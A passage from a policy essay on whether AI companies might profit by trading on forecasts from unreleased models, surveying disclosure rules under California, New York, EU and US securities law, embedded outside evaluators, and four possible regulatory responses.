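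The essay argues that companies will trade regardless, because an advantage shrinks when others share it. It claims that the advantage's total value is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it, so a second firm would cut the total in half. That seems too steep, since in the earlier example of a share worth $112, the total profit falls only from $36,000 with one trader to $32,000 with two. An AI company with all the bargaining power could license its model to two trading firms and collect nearly as much as it could make by trading alone, without having to build a trading firm.

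But the essay also points out that many former traders now work at AI companies, and estimates that a laboratory could build a trading operation earning $1 billion or more within a year. One reader replied that shopping centres rent space to coffee shops instead of making coffee themselves. Specialization is a good reason to sell a general tool, and I find the comparison persuasive for most kinds of trading, because trading firms have spent decades building the other things they need. It is weaker for trades based on reading public documents, which require little beyond the model and some capital.

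### What companies have to reveal

None of the main AI safety laws requires a company to say whether it trades with its own models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they make a new frontier model available to outsiders, and to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from using models internally. The law defines these as risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage from incidents such as weapons development, cyberattacks or loss of control, so large profits made at other traders' expense don't count.

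Companies normally send these summaries every three months, which may not be often enough to catch a short period of private use. A randomly timed filing has only about a 46% chance of falling within a 42-day interval like the one for Mythos Preview.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. The Act places oversight in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department would be well placed to ask developers about trading, but the Act doesn't require it to.

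In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain threshold of training computation. Regulators may therefore learn about a model before the public does, although it is less clear how the rule applies to a model that will never be sold. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to provide a detailed safety report by the time a model reaches the market. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks to society, which could conceivably include a private forecasting advantage, but the code has no requirement specific to trading.

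Securities law would require more disclosure now that Anthropic is listed. Regulation FD bars the company from telling selected investors about an important unreleased model unless they agree to keep the news confidential. Anthropic generally does not have to announce the model publicly, because American law does not require companies to disclose everything investors would like to know. Its accounts would include any trading profits, but it could usually avoid reporting trading as a separate business if it made up less than a tenth of each of revenue, profit and assets.

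American law also requires any firm that manages at least $100 million of listed shares, including its own investments, to publish its holdings every quarter. A large, long-term portfolio would therefore show up. But the filings leave out futures, short positions, and anything the firm buys and sells within the quarter, so a forecasting business could easily go undetected.

Outside assessors can see things that companies leave out of their filings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. OpenAI's post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements covering METR, Apollo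 Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors look for safety problems and, unlike bank examiners, don't check what a company is trading. An assessor might come across a trading operation by chance, but the companies could make the assessments more useful by adding trading to the agreed scope.

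### Four possible rules

The mildest rule would require a company to announce that a new model exists once its staff start using it widely. Employees could then no longer profit from knowing about the model before the public does, though they could still bet on its release date. Investors would know that the company might have a lead, but the company would keep its forecasting advantage because it would not have to share its forecasts.

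Disclosure could also speed up rivals. Suppose a competitor is considering a $1 billion project that would be worth $2 billion if it succeeded, but thinks the chance of success is only 30%. It expects to lose $400 million, so it doesn't start. If another company's announcement raises its estimate to 90%, it expects to gain $800 million and goes ahead. Society may benefit if the result is a useful product, but not if the competitor only takes trading profits from the other company or neglects safety to catch up.

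OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That timing is only weak evidence that the announcement sped up OpenAI's progress, since OpenAI was probably already working on similar abilities. Rivals also learn much less from hearing that a "Model 2" exists than from a description of how it works. The concern that announcements speed up rivals is therefore more a reason to keep them short than to avoid them.

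Confidential reports to a regulator would reveal less to rivals than public reports and could contain more information. To be useful, they should show how much the model's forecasts improve on market prices, and they should be due when internal use begins rather than at the end of the quarter. But officials who read the reports could misuse them too, so those officials would also need trading restrictions.

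Companies already restrict staff trading. OpenAI bans employees from using confidential information in outside markets, and other companies have been extending their policies to prediction markets. Polymarket's transactions are publicly traceable, which helps investigators spot suspicious bets, but its users can hide behind pseudonyms or place bets through friends. Companies could reduce the temptation to bet on inside information by announcing release dates as soon as they set them, though this would also help rivals time their own launches.

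Restricting trading by the company itself would address the forecasting advantage more directly. The Volcker Rule, which has barred American banks from most trading for their own profit since 2015, is a precedent. A similar rule for AI companies would have to let them invest spare cash in government bonds and protect themselves against currency movements. It would also have to cover affiliated funds and deals in which a trading firm shares its profits with an AI company. The main drawback is that markets would lose any forecasts that might have improved prices months ahead. That loss seems small for now, because no AI company is known to be trading this way.

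A rule could also require a company to offer early access to all financial firms on equal terms. This would stop the company from selling an advantage to one bank, but it might encourage the company to trade for itself, since it could no longer charge for an exclusive licence. Equal access therefore works better alongside a limit on the company's own trading.

Equal access is also harder to justify when a model is dangerous, and forcing a company to sell has drawbacks, as Transformer notes. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its strongest cybersecurity tools, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. A similar system could set the same conditions for every bank without opening the model to everyone. A company could also restrict what customers do with an unreleased model, as Anthropic did with the banks. That would prevent a trading advantage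 as long as the company could detect and punish prohibited uses.
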